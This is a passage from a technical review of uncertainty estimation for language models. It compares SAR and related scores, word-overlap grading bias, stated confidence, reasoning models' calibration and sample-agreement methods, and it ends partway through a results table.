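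Semantic entropy also pools the probabilities of answers that agree, but it treats any two answers as either equivalent or different, while SentSAR weights them by how similar they are. Duan and colleagues argue that SentSAR's approach suits long answers better. They checked semantic entropy's yes-or-no judgements by hand on 120 questions with answers averaging more than 20 tokens, and considered about 36.7% of the judgements wrong. Kuhn and colleagues had found far fewer errors on shorter answers.

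The constant $t$ sets how much the other answers count. Duan and colleagues call it a temperature, but it is unrelated to sampling. They set it to 0.001, which multiplies the similarity term by 1,000. Suppose a model gives three different answers, each with a probability of 0.2, and every pair has a similarity of 0.9. The sum inside the logarithm is then 0.2 + 1,000 × 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 360.2, and SentSAR is −5.89. If the similarity were only 0.1, the sum would be 40.2 and SentSAR would be −3.69. An answer's own probability contributes only 0.2 to either sum, so SentSAR mostly measures agreement between answers, with more weight on the more probable ones. SentSAR can be negative, so it cannot be read as a probability.

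The extreme setting made little difference. With $t = 1$, the full method's AUROC was 0.752 instead of 0.753 for OPT-13B on CoQA, and 0.822 instead of 0.823 for LLaMA-7B on TriviaQA. With $t = 10$, which shrinks the contribution of the other answers, the two scores fell to 0.743 and 0.813.

The full method, SAR, uses the SentSAR formula but replaces each answer's probability with

$$p'(y \mid x) = e^{-\text{TokenSAR}(y)}$$

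For "density of an object", this raises the value from 0.08 to 0.74. The replacement also removes most of the length penalty. SentSAR alone keeps the raw probabilities, so it tends to rate longer answers as less certain.

### The original experiments

Duan and colleagues tested models of up to 33 billion parameters on five question-answering datasets. They graded one greedy answer from each model to each question and computed the uncertainty from 5 or 10 samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the greedy answer as right if its Rouge-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was above 0.5.

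The table gives average AUROC. The first column covers four instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The second covers pretrained OPT and LLaMA models on CoQA and TriviaQA, with a more lenient Rouge-L threshold of 0.3.

| Score | Instruction-tuned models | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.675 | 0.643 |
| Length-normalised predictive entropy | 0.644 | 0.712 |
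| Semantic entropy | 0.653 | 0.731 |
| TokenSAR | 0.678 | 0.715 |
| SentSAR | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| SAR | 0.724 | 0.742 |

TokenSAR barely improves on the better of the two simple entropies. The better one was plain predictive entropy on the instruction-tuned models and the length-normalised version on the pretrained ones, and TokenSAR led it by 0.003 in both cases. TokenSAR is still useful to someone who doesn't know in advance whether to normalise, because it matched the better entropy each time.

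The larger gains come from comparing answers. SentSAR had the highest average on the instruction-tuned models, and adding token weights lowered that average slightly. On the pretrained models, SAR did best, while SentSAR did worse than length-normalised entropy. SAR's advantage over SentSAR there is hard to attribute to the relevance weights, because SAR also normalises for length and SentSAR does not. A version of SentSAR with ordinary length-normalised probabilities would separate the two effects, but the comparison does not include one.

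SAR's results depended somewhat on the model used to measure similarity. With a RoBERTa model trained to compare sentences, SAR beat semantic entropy by 0.022 to 0.036 on four OPT models. With OPT-13B measuring similarity instead, the margin fell to 0.008 to 0.017.

SentSAR with two samples per question was faster than predictive entropy and semantic entropy with five, and had a higher AUROC on both datasets. It took 2.64 seconds and reached an AUROC of 0.708 on SciQ and 0.685 on TriviaQA. Predictive entropy took 5.28 seconds and reached 0.692 and 0.657, and semantic entropy took 6.78 seconds and reached 0.673 and 0.634. SentSAR was faster only because it used fewer samples. With five samples, it was the slowest of the three at 7.86 seconds, because comparing the answers took 2.58 seconds.

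Duan and colleagues also tested SAR on two sets of medical exam questions, with mixed results. On MedMCQA, its AUROC was 0.717 for Vicuna-13B and 0.702 for LLaMA-2-13B-chat, compared with 0.685 and 0.655 for semantic entropy. On MedQA, SAR scored between 0.598 and 0.635 across three models, at most 0.015 above semantic entropy and in one case 0.001 below it. Using the MedQA scores to decide which answers to check would be only modestly better than chance. The medical comparison also omits plain predictive entropy, the strongest of the older methods on instruction-tuned models.

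### Word overlap as a test of correctness

All of these AUROC values depend on Rouge-L to decide which answers are right. Rouge-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It then combines the sequence's share of the answer with its share of the reference:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the fraction of the answer's words that are in the shared sequence, and $R$ is the fraction of the reference's words that are in it. If the reference is "density", the answer "density" scores 1. "Density of an object" has $P = 1/4$ and $R = 1$, so it scores 0.4, which counts as right at a threshold of 0.3 but wrong at 0.5. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong at both thresholds.

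Rouge-L can also mark wrong answers as correct. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that an answer differing from the reference only by a "not" still gets a high score.

Random grading errors would pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. Errors correlated with the uncertainty score are more serious, as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Rouge-L gives long answers lower grades, and scores based on raw sequence probability rate long answers as uncertain, so Rouge-L's mistakes inflate the AUROC of these scores. When Santilli and colleagues used answer length alone as an uncertainty score, it was competitive under word-overlap grading but came last when language models did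 the grading. The language-model graders also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers.

Santilli and colleagues did not test SAR, but their argument applies to its experiments. Predictive entropy and SentSAR use raw probabilities, so they are likely to benefit from the bias more than TokenSAR and SAR. The results for OPT-30B on CoQA fit this pattern. At a threshold of 0.5, where more long answers are marked wrong, TokenSAR and SentSAR tied at 0.723. At 0.3, TokenSAR scored 0.746 and SentSAR 0.698. The bias is therefore a reason to doubt SentSAR's narrow lead over SAR on the instruction-tuned models, but it is a weaker explanation for SAR's lead over the older methods.

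Duan and colleagues also graded answers by how similar in meaning they were to the reference, and their methods still performed best in most cases. However, both the grading and SAR used sentence-similarity models, which may make the same mistakes. This would again favour SAR.

### Ranking without calibration

Duan and colleagues report AUROC but no ECE. SAR's values have no fixed range, so turning them into percentages requires a curve that maps them to accuracy. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues fit such curves, but all of their methods need a held-out set of outputs, and those that aim at calibration also need a quality grade for each output. SAR can rank answers without these grades but would need them to give calibrated confidence scores.

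Later work has not measured SAR's calibration. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists SAR among the methods that researchers have evaluated only for ranking. The paper's own comparison of 16 methods on answers without written reasoning measures ECE but does not include SAR.

### Later benchmarks

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues tested SAR and both of its parts on Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, across question answering, translation and summarisation. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is based on the average quality of the outputs that remain as the most uncertain are discarded. Random discarding scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. They measured quality with AlignScore, a language model trained to check whether two texts agree on the facts. The table groups the results by output length in characters. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric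 mean of the token probabilities, so it ranks outputs exactly as TokenSAR would with equal weights.

| Output length | Sequence probability | Perplexity | TokenSAR | Semantic entropy | SentSAR | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
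| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.52 |

TokenSAR's results were never more than 0.01 away from perplexity's. Its token weights made no real difference even on long outputs, which have many filler words to discount.

SentSAR does badly on outputs of more than 85 characters, but SAR still does well. This is probably because the raw probabilities of long texts can differ by many orders of magnitude, so one sample can dominate the sum however similar the others are. SAR avoids this by averaging over tokens first. SAR's results on these longer outputs also count against the view of Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, that it suits only short responses. They say that the computation it needs grows factorially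 with length, but the formulas require only one comparison per token and one per pair of samples.

Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*. They used six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers, which avoids the problems of grading by word overlap. The table shows their AUROC results, averaged over the six models, for TriviaQA and for Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

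| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.721 | 0.872 |
| TokenSAR | 0.701 | 0.856 |
| Sequence probability | 0.753 | 0.873 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.740 | 0.863 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.774 | 0.833 |
| SentSAR | 0.747 | 0.867 |
| SAR | 0.751 | 0.873 |
| Semantic token clustering | 0.794 | 0.889 |

TokenSAR was worse than perplexity in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and equal in the other. Both scores use the same greedy answer, so the relevance weights made the results worse. The prompts asked for answers of a few words, which contain little filler for the weights to discount. SAR did better than TokenSAR but only matched sequence probability, which needs no extra samples or second model.

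Sequence probability and perplexity often do about as well as SAR, or better, in other benchmarks too. In *CoCoA*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, again using the prediction rejection ratio. On question answering with greedy answers, SAR scored 0.414, 0.462 and 0.481. It beat semantic entropy on every model but was about level with sequence probability, which scored 0.409, 0.475 and 0.475. SAR was better than sequence probability at translation and much worse at summarisation. When the answer was the most probable of several samples, perplexity beat SAR on question answering for all three models. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026), SAR was within 0.01 of sequence probability on CoQA for three of four models and 0.06 behind on the fourth. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions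 about a passage, perplexity equalled or beat SAR on all four.

SAR's performance also varies widely by subject. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SAR had an AUROC of 0.847 on TriviaQA with one model, compared with 0.784 for perplexity. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, SAR's AUROC was 0.637 with another model but only 0.397 with the first, where wrong answers tended to look more certain than right ones. General-purpose similarity models may be part of the problem, because two solutions can read almost identically and end in different numbers. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues mention this weakness in their own method, which uses the same kind of similarity model.

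They also identify a problem with SAR, which averages the uncertainty of all the sampled answers into a single score for the question, although a user normally sees only one answer. If four samples agree and the answer shown differs from them, the uncertainty score can still be low. Their alternative, CoCoA, multiplies the uncertainty of the answer shown by its average dissimilarity to the samples. With sequence probability as the uncertainty measure, CoCoA scored 0.451, 0.509 and 0.511 on the greedy question-answering test, better than SAR on every model.

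Cao and colleagues' semantic token clustering adds up the probabilities of tokens that mean roughly the same thing at each step, such as "TV" and "television", and then multiplies the totals across the answer. This addresses the problem of competing wordings without drawing more samples, but it needs the probabilities of tokens the model did not choose. For Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, it added 3 seconds of computation over 3,610 questions, while SAR added 1,608 seconds.

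## Can a model simply be asked how sure it is?

Any chat model can write "85%" after an answer, even if its provider hides the token probabilities. Stating confidence takes a few extra tokens and needs no second model, and the number refers to the answer itself, however it is worded. The number usually carries some information about whether the answer is right, but it is usually too high, by an amount that depends on the prompt, the model and whether the model reasons first.

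### Ways of asking

Tian and colleagues tried several prompts in 2023. With the simplest, the model gives a guess and the probability that it is correct, from 0.0 to 1.0, in a single response. With others, it gives two or four guesses and a probability for each, and the researchers used the guess with the highest probability as the answer. In the two-stage versions, the model first gives only its guesses, then gives their probabilities in a second message.

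Asking for several guesses is an idea from psychology, where researchers found that people are less overconfident after considering alternatives. A model asked for one guess at the capital of Australia might give Canberra a probability of 0.95. If it is asked for four guesses, it will probably assign some probability to Sydney and Melbourne, and might lower Canberra to 0.7.

A model can also state its confidence as a phrase, chosen from a list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". Tian and colleagues converted the phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people. In a second version, they assigned each phrase the model's accuracy on held-out questions where it had used that phrase, which requires labelled answers.

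They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-chat on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, and on all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The table gives the ECE of the one-stage prompts. The first column of figures is a comparison score that the paper calls "label probability".

| Model | Test set | "Label probability" | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses | Phrase, survey values |
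|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| | SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.065 | 0.166 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.203 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.148 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 | 0.241 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.053 |
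| | SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.207 | 0.151 | 0.253 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.372 | 0.443 |
| Claude 2 | TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.085 |
| | SciQ | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.048 | 0.238 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.359 | 0.274 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 | TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.179 |
| | SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.340 | 0.231 | 0.376 |

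A single stated guess had a lower ECE than label probability in 12 of the 15 settings, and four guesses did in 14. For gpt-3.5-turbo on SciQ, ECE was 0.256 with label probability, 0.234 with one guess and 0.065 with four. The extra guesses lowered ECE for every model on SciQ and TruthfulQA, but made little difference or raised it on TriviaQA, where one guess was already fairly well calibrated. Phrases did about as well as a single number and usually worse than four guesses.

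Small changes to the prompt affected calibration. When Tian and colleagues tested two-stage prompts on gpt-3.5-turbo, asking the model to rate its guesses in a separate message gave a higher ECE than the matching one-stage prompt in seven of nine comparisons. With one guess on SciQ, ECE rose from 0.234 to 0.340.

### What the comparison was with

Tian and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is often better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. However, their "label probability" is the ten-sample estimate mentioned earlier, the share of samples that match the most common answer. The results therefore compare stated confidence with agreement among samples, and do not establish that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities.

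When all ten samples agree, the score is 1, and temperature scaling cannot change it. The Claude models' default sampling settings excluded the less likely tokens, which tends to make samples agree more. Doubling the number of samples did not meaningfully improve gpt-3.5-turbo's calibration, so the small sample size is not the main problem.

The advantage of stated confidence is mostly in the level of the scores. After temperature scaling, gpt-3.5-turbo's Brier score on SciQ was 0.223 for agreement, 0.214 for one stated guess and 0.209 for four. These differences are much smaller than those in ECE.

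For Claude 1 and Llama 2, the gain was weaker still. On TriviaQA, Claude 1's Brier score after scaling was 0.117 for agreement and between 0.158 and 0.176 for stated numbers. Llama 2 scored 0.156 for agreement and between 0.182 and 0.194 for stated numbers. Some of this difference may reflect accuracy, because the most common of ten answers is not always the answer the model gives when it also has to state a probability. But in these results, when labels were available to correct the scale, sampling ten answers from either model worked better than asking it for a number.

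The paper says its ECE averages squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, but its figures seem to average absolute gaps, as standard ECE does. For gpt-3.5-turbo's P(True) score on SciQ, the ECE and the Brier score after temperature scaling are both 0.309. If nearly every confidence were 1, standard ECE and the Brier score would both about equal the error rate, while the squared version of ECE would be about 0.10. The paper's figures are therefore probably on about the same scale as those in other papers.

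### The case against

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested five models on eight datasets covering commonsense, arithmetic, symbolic reasoning, law and business ethics. Their basic prompt told the model to answer the question and give its confidence. The table shows averages over the eight datasets.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
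|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

Most of the stated confidence scores were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models imitate the way people talk about confidence. For every model except GPT-4, using the scores to separate right answers from wrong ones was not much better than guessing.

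They then tried four other prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the second, they asked for several guesses, as Tian and colleagues had done. In the third, they showed the model its answer in a new conversation and asked how likely it was to be correct. In the fourth, they asked for a confidence in each reasoning step and multiplied these together, so five steps at 95% give an overall confidence of 77%. No prompt was best in every case. Showing the answer in a new conversation helped GPT-4 most consistently, and asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5.

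Some of the improvement in ECE came from more accurate answers rather than better confidence estimates. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the GSM8K problems right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was only 0.064, even though its confidence scores could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with agreement among five samples, using GPT-3.5 and five of the datasets.

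| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, after step-by-step reasoning | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Stated, with several guesses | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.187 | 0.730 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that agreement is better for both calibration and discrimination. That is true on average when the stated score comes from the step-by-step prompt. But asking for several guesses gave a slightly lower ECE than agreement, consistent with Tian and colleagues' results. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Xiong and colleagues used harder tasks and paid more attention to AUROC, where agreement is clearly better.

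The order of a model's guesses may be more reliable than the confidence scores it gives them. Xiong and colleagues sampled several ranked lists of guesses from GPT-4 and fitted the answer probabilities that best explained the rankings. Over six datasets, the average ECE was 0.069, compared with 0.120 for simple agreement, while AUROC was nearly the same at 0.676 and 0.669.

### Reasoning first

Tian and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not noticeably improve the calibration of stated confidence in gpt-3.5-turbo, which wrote a short explanation before its guess. Newer reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, or on the outputs of models that were, and write much longer chains of reasoning in which they consider alternatives, check their work and change their approach.

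*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. All the models, including the ordinary ones, had to reason step by step about the question, then about their confidence, and then choose one of ten ranges from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The table shows three of the comparisons on TriviaQA and on NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous factual questions.

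| Model | Reasoning model? | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | No | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Yes | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 | No | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | Yes | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
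| EXAONE-3.5 | No | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | Yes | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

Across six datasets, Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models on every confidence measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The reasoning models had better calibration and discrimination even where they were less accurate, so accuracy alone cannot explain the gain.

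In the other three, the ordinary model had a higher AUROC, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to the multiple-choice format. An ordinary model tended to state 95% confidence when its answer was among the options. If its answer was missing, which was a sign that something was wrong, it picked the closest option and stated 85%.

Qwen3 should provide the cleanest test because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. Its reported ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.207 to 0.063 with reasoning on. However, the paper prints identical figures for Qwen3 with reasoning and for another model, QwQ, on all six datasets. One set was probably copied by mistake, so this comparison is hard to rely on.

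Several further tests suggest that exploring alternatives improves calibration. Yoon and colleagues stopped models at different points in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the chain got longer, while the ordinary models' did not. Removing the passages that explored alternatives or backtracked made calibration worse, and ordinary models improved when the prompt included examples of longer, exploratory reasoning. Telling a model to reason about its confidence had only a limited effect. These results fit the lack of improvement in Tian and colleagues' test, since a short explanation in support of one guess explores few alternatives.

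Reasoning does not remove the overconfidence. On NonambigQA, all the reasoning models still had an ECE of about 0.2 or more. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. The stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses, and most wrong answers also came with one of a few high values.

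### Can another model read the confidence from the reasoning?

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked whether a reasoning model already has a hidden estimate of its uncertainty or has to form one by writing out alternatives. They gave 270 factual and mathematical questions to DeepSeek R1-32B, the same model as R1-Distill-Qwen above. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off at a set number of tokens, or by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop early.

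With no reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance. Reasoning for 100 to 500 tokens raised it to 0.80, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On the factual questions, about 220 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy hardly changed. Wrong answers still had an average stated confidence of about 80%. Semantic entropy, computed from ten short answers that used about as many tokens in total, reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the same questions.

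Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers DeepSeek had considered and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. They used the entropy of this prediction as an uncertainty score. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the score predicted DeepSeek's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence.

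They conclude that the model has no hidden estimate to draw on and that its stated confidence summarises the alternatives in the text. The results support the second claim better than the first. The two scores were about equally useful but did not rank the answers in the same order, with a rank correlation of only 0.57. GPT-4o-mini may also have used its own knowledge. It was instructed to add the correct answer to the list of options, and if it favoured that answer, its prediction would be less certain whenever DeepSeek was wrong. GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge cannot fully explain the results, though, because its score improved as it was given more of the reasoning.

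### How a model computes its stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) found evidence of the kind of internal estimate that Podolak and Verma doubt. The study mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, on TriviaQA questions answered without written reasoning. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

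Each layer of a language model computes a set of numbers, called activations, at every token. Kumaran and colleagues wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence when the prompt asks for it or has already done so by the end of the answer. They focused on the activations at the line break right after the answer. The request for a confidence comes later, and activations at a token can depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations at the line break cannot be a response to the request.

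They changed the activations at this point and watched what happened to the stated confidence:

- Adding a pattern typical of high-confidence answers raised it, and a pattern typical of low-confidence answers lowered it. The same changes at the very next token had no effect.
- Copying the activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered it, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying them from another high-confidence answer had much less effect.
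- Stopping the model from looking back at the question and answer when it stated its confidence had no more effect than a control change. With a short prompt, stopping it from looking back at the line break changed the stated value about 21% of the time, compared with about 10% for the control.

The evidence suggests that Gemma forms a confidence estimate as it finishes the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when asked. The interventions had only partial effects, and Kumaran and colleagues describe this process as the main route but not the only one.

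They also tested whether the stored estimate just summarizes the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations at the point where the model chooses the first token of its answer did not affect stated confidence. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect more than token probabilities, although the activations also leave most of the variation unexplained.

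In the same experiments, stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Since the two signals overlap so little, combining them might work better than using either alone.

The pattern at the line break also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, with other datasets and prompts, and in most tests on Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little effect because information about confidence was also spread through the reasoning text. The two studies are compatible if a model can hold a rough estimate without writing anything down, and written reasoning can improve that estimate and make it visible to other readers. DeepSeek may have done poorly without reasoning partly because it had learned to reason before answering.

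### Frontier models in 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by subject experts. Its leaderboard reports each model's accuracy and a calibration error based on stated confidence. This error is a root mean square, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does, so the two measures are not directly comparable. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the first models tested had calibration errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, April 2025) reported that o3 and o4-mini had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors.

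Calibration errors have continued to fall, but so has the error that a model would get by always stating 100%, which is about equal to its error rate and so falls as accuracy rises. The table compares the two errors for the most accurate model in August 2025, from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, and for the five most accurate models with a reported calibration error in late 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Approximate error if it always stated 100% |
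|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, August 2025 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Most accurate, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |
| Second | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| Third | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| Fourth | 44.5% | 51% | 55% |
| Fifth | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |

The most accurate model in late 2026 has a lower calibration error than the leader of August 2025, but its error is closer to what it would get by always claiming to be certain. The third and fourth models do little better than they would by always claiming certainty. Only the second comes anywhere near being calibrated. Its error of 20% is the lowest on the leaderboard, but it is about as accurate as the third, so good calibration on these questions seems to depend on more than general ability.

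The test also makes good calibration difficult. Its creators kept questions that several leading models had answered wrongly, which selects for questions that mislead models. Confidence that is reasonable on ordinary questions will look too high on these.

Other tests also find large differences between models:

- *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its answers fell in the 90–100% range. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.
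- *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of multiple-choice questions, gives Claude Opus 4.6 the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst, 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better.
- In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had an ECE of 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3. At the highest confidence level, the gap was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 but 0.12 for Gemini 3.1, so a user could rely on "certain" from one and not from the other.

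These are all confidences in an answer the model has already given, but a model can also forecast whether it will succeed before it tries. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) treats this forecast as a different quantity because the model has not yet seen its own solution. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave each a probability of success. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The forecasts ranked its successes above its failures with an AUROC of 0.714, even though the model had already left out every problem it gave less than a 50% chance.

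## How does agreement among sampled answers become a confidence score?

Models tend to repeat the answers they get right and to vary more on questions they get wrong. To compute an agreement score, software asks the model the same question several times and uses the share of samples that give the same answer as the confidence score. This needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any model. In most tests it has had a better Brier score than token probabilities, P(True) or stated confidence. However, it requires extra samples, and some error remains no matter how many samples one draws.

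### Counting the answers

The software sends the same prompt $n$ times at a sampling temperature above zero, so the model writes $n$ different reasoning chains. It extracts the final answer from each chain and groups equivalent answers. It then returns the most common answer, and that answer's share of the samples is the agreement score. This procedure, called self-consistency, began as a way to raise accuracy by majority vote.

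Answers are easy to group when they are numbers or multiple-choice letters. For free text, researchers can use the two-way entailment test from semantic entropy. For programs, *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) ran each one on 100 test cases and grouped the programs that gave the same results.

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compare three ways of turning the counts into a score. If the samples contain $m$ distinct answers with shares $f_1 \ge f_2 \ge \dots \ge f_m$, the scores are

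$$\text{Agreement} = f_1, \qquad \text{Distance} = f_1 - f_2, \qquad \text{Entropy score} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i \log f_i}{\log m}$$

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. Agreement is 0.6, and the gap between the shares of the top two answers is 0.3. The entropy is 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.898. Dividing by log 3 = 1.099 gives 0.817, and subtracting that from 1 gives an entropy score of 0.18.

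The entropy score depends heavily on what the entropy is divided by. Dividing by log 10, the largest entropy ten samples can have, would give 0.61 instead of 0.18. Dividing by the log of the number of distinct answers can also give more scattered votes a higher score. For example, a 5–4–1 split scores 0.14, while a 5–5 split scores 0. When all samples agree, the formula divides zero by zero, and the natural score is 1.

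Lyu and colleagues argue that agreement ignores useful information because it uses only the top answer's share of the samples. They compare two cases with ten possible answers, where the top answer has 50% of the samples and agreement is therefore 0.5. In the first case, the runner-up has 49%. In the second, the other nine answers share the rest equally. The distance between the top two shares is 0.01 in the first case and 0.44 in the second, but the entropy score is 0.67 in the first and 0.22 in the second. The distance therefore gives more confidence to the top answer in the second case, while the entropy score gives more to the top answer in the first.

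Any score from ten samples is also a rough estimate. If the model answers Canberra with probability $p$ on each run, the standard error of its share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

or about 0.15 for $p = 0.6$ and $n = 10$. A second set of ten samples could easily give 0.5 or 0.7. Picking the most common answer also pushes the score up, because the winner is partly a matter of luck. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the larger share among ten samples averages 0.62.

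Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperatures near zero, the samples all agree whether or not the answer is right. Lyu and colleagues used 0.4, while other studies have used values up to 1, so their agreement scores are not directly comparable.

### Tests on eleven models

Lyu and colleagues drew 40 samples per question on nine datasets covering mathematics, planning, relational reasoning and questions that require several facts. The table gives average Brier scores. The last column shows the best of the other scores they tested on each model.

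| Model | Agreement | Entropy score | Distance | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
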